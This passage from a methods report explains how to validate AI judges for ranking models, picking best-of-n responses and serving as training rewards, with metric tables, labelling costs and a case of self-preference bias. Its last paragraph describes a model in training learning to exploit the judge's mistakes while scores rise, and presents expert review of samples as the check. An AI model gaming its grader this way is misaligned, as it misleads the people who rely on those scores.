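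It also shows that the judge used for selection or training can't measure the result. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found a real case in search engines when it used models that reorder search results as judges of search systems. Each judge tended to give its highest scores to the system that used the same model or a closely related one.

### What to measure for each use

The labelled set should match the decision the judge will make:

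| Use | What to measure | What experts should label |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the share of model pairs in the right order | Responses from the models being ranked, with the most labels for those close together |
| Choosing a response | Recovery, how often the judge picks the best response, and how often the top score is tied | All n responses to each prompt, generated as they will be in the product |
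| Training a model | Correlation within each prompt, and the share of the judge's favourite responses that are bad | New responses from several stages of training |

Before a judge is used to rank models, a useful first check is whether it correctly orders a few models that clearly differ in quality. A judge that fails is unsuitable for ranking. Passing isn't enough to show that the judge can choose between close competitors, because testing that requires expert labels on those models' responses.

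For best-of-n selection, the judge should also be tested in the format the product will use. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges once by their pairwise choices and once by their single scores, and the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was only 0.66. The test should use the same number of responses per prompt as the product, because recovery with two responses doesn't establish recovery with eight.

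Measuring recovery takes a lot of labelling. Landesberg estimated GPT-5's recovery at 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%, using the reference scores for a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts. With four responses per prompt, that is about 2,000 labels. With 100 prompts, the interval would be more than twice as wide, but still narrow enough to tell a judge that captures most of the gain from one that captures almost none.

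During training, the experts should regularly read a sample of the responses that the judge rates highest, without seeing its scores. If they reject a growing share while the judge's average score rises, the model is learning the judge's mistakes, and the team should stop training or change the judge. The experts should also read a random sample of responses, because the highest-rated ones don't show how the model usually performs.
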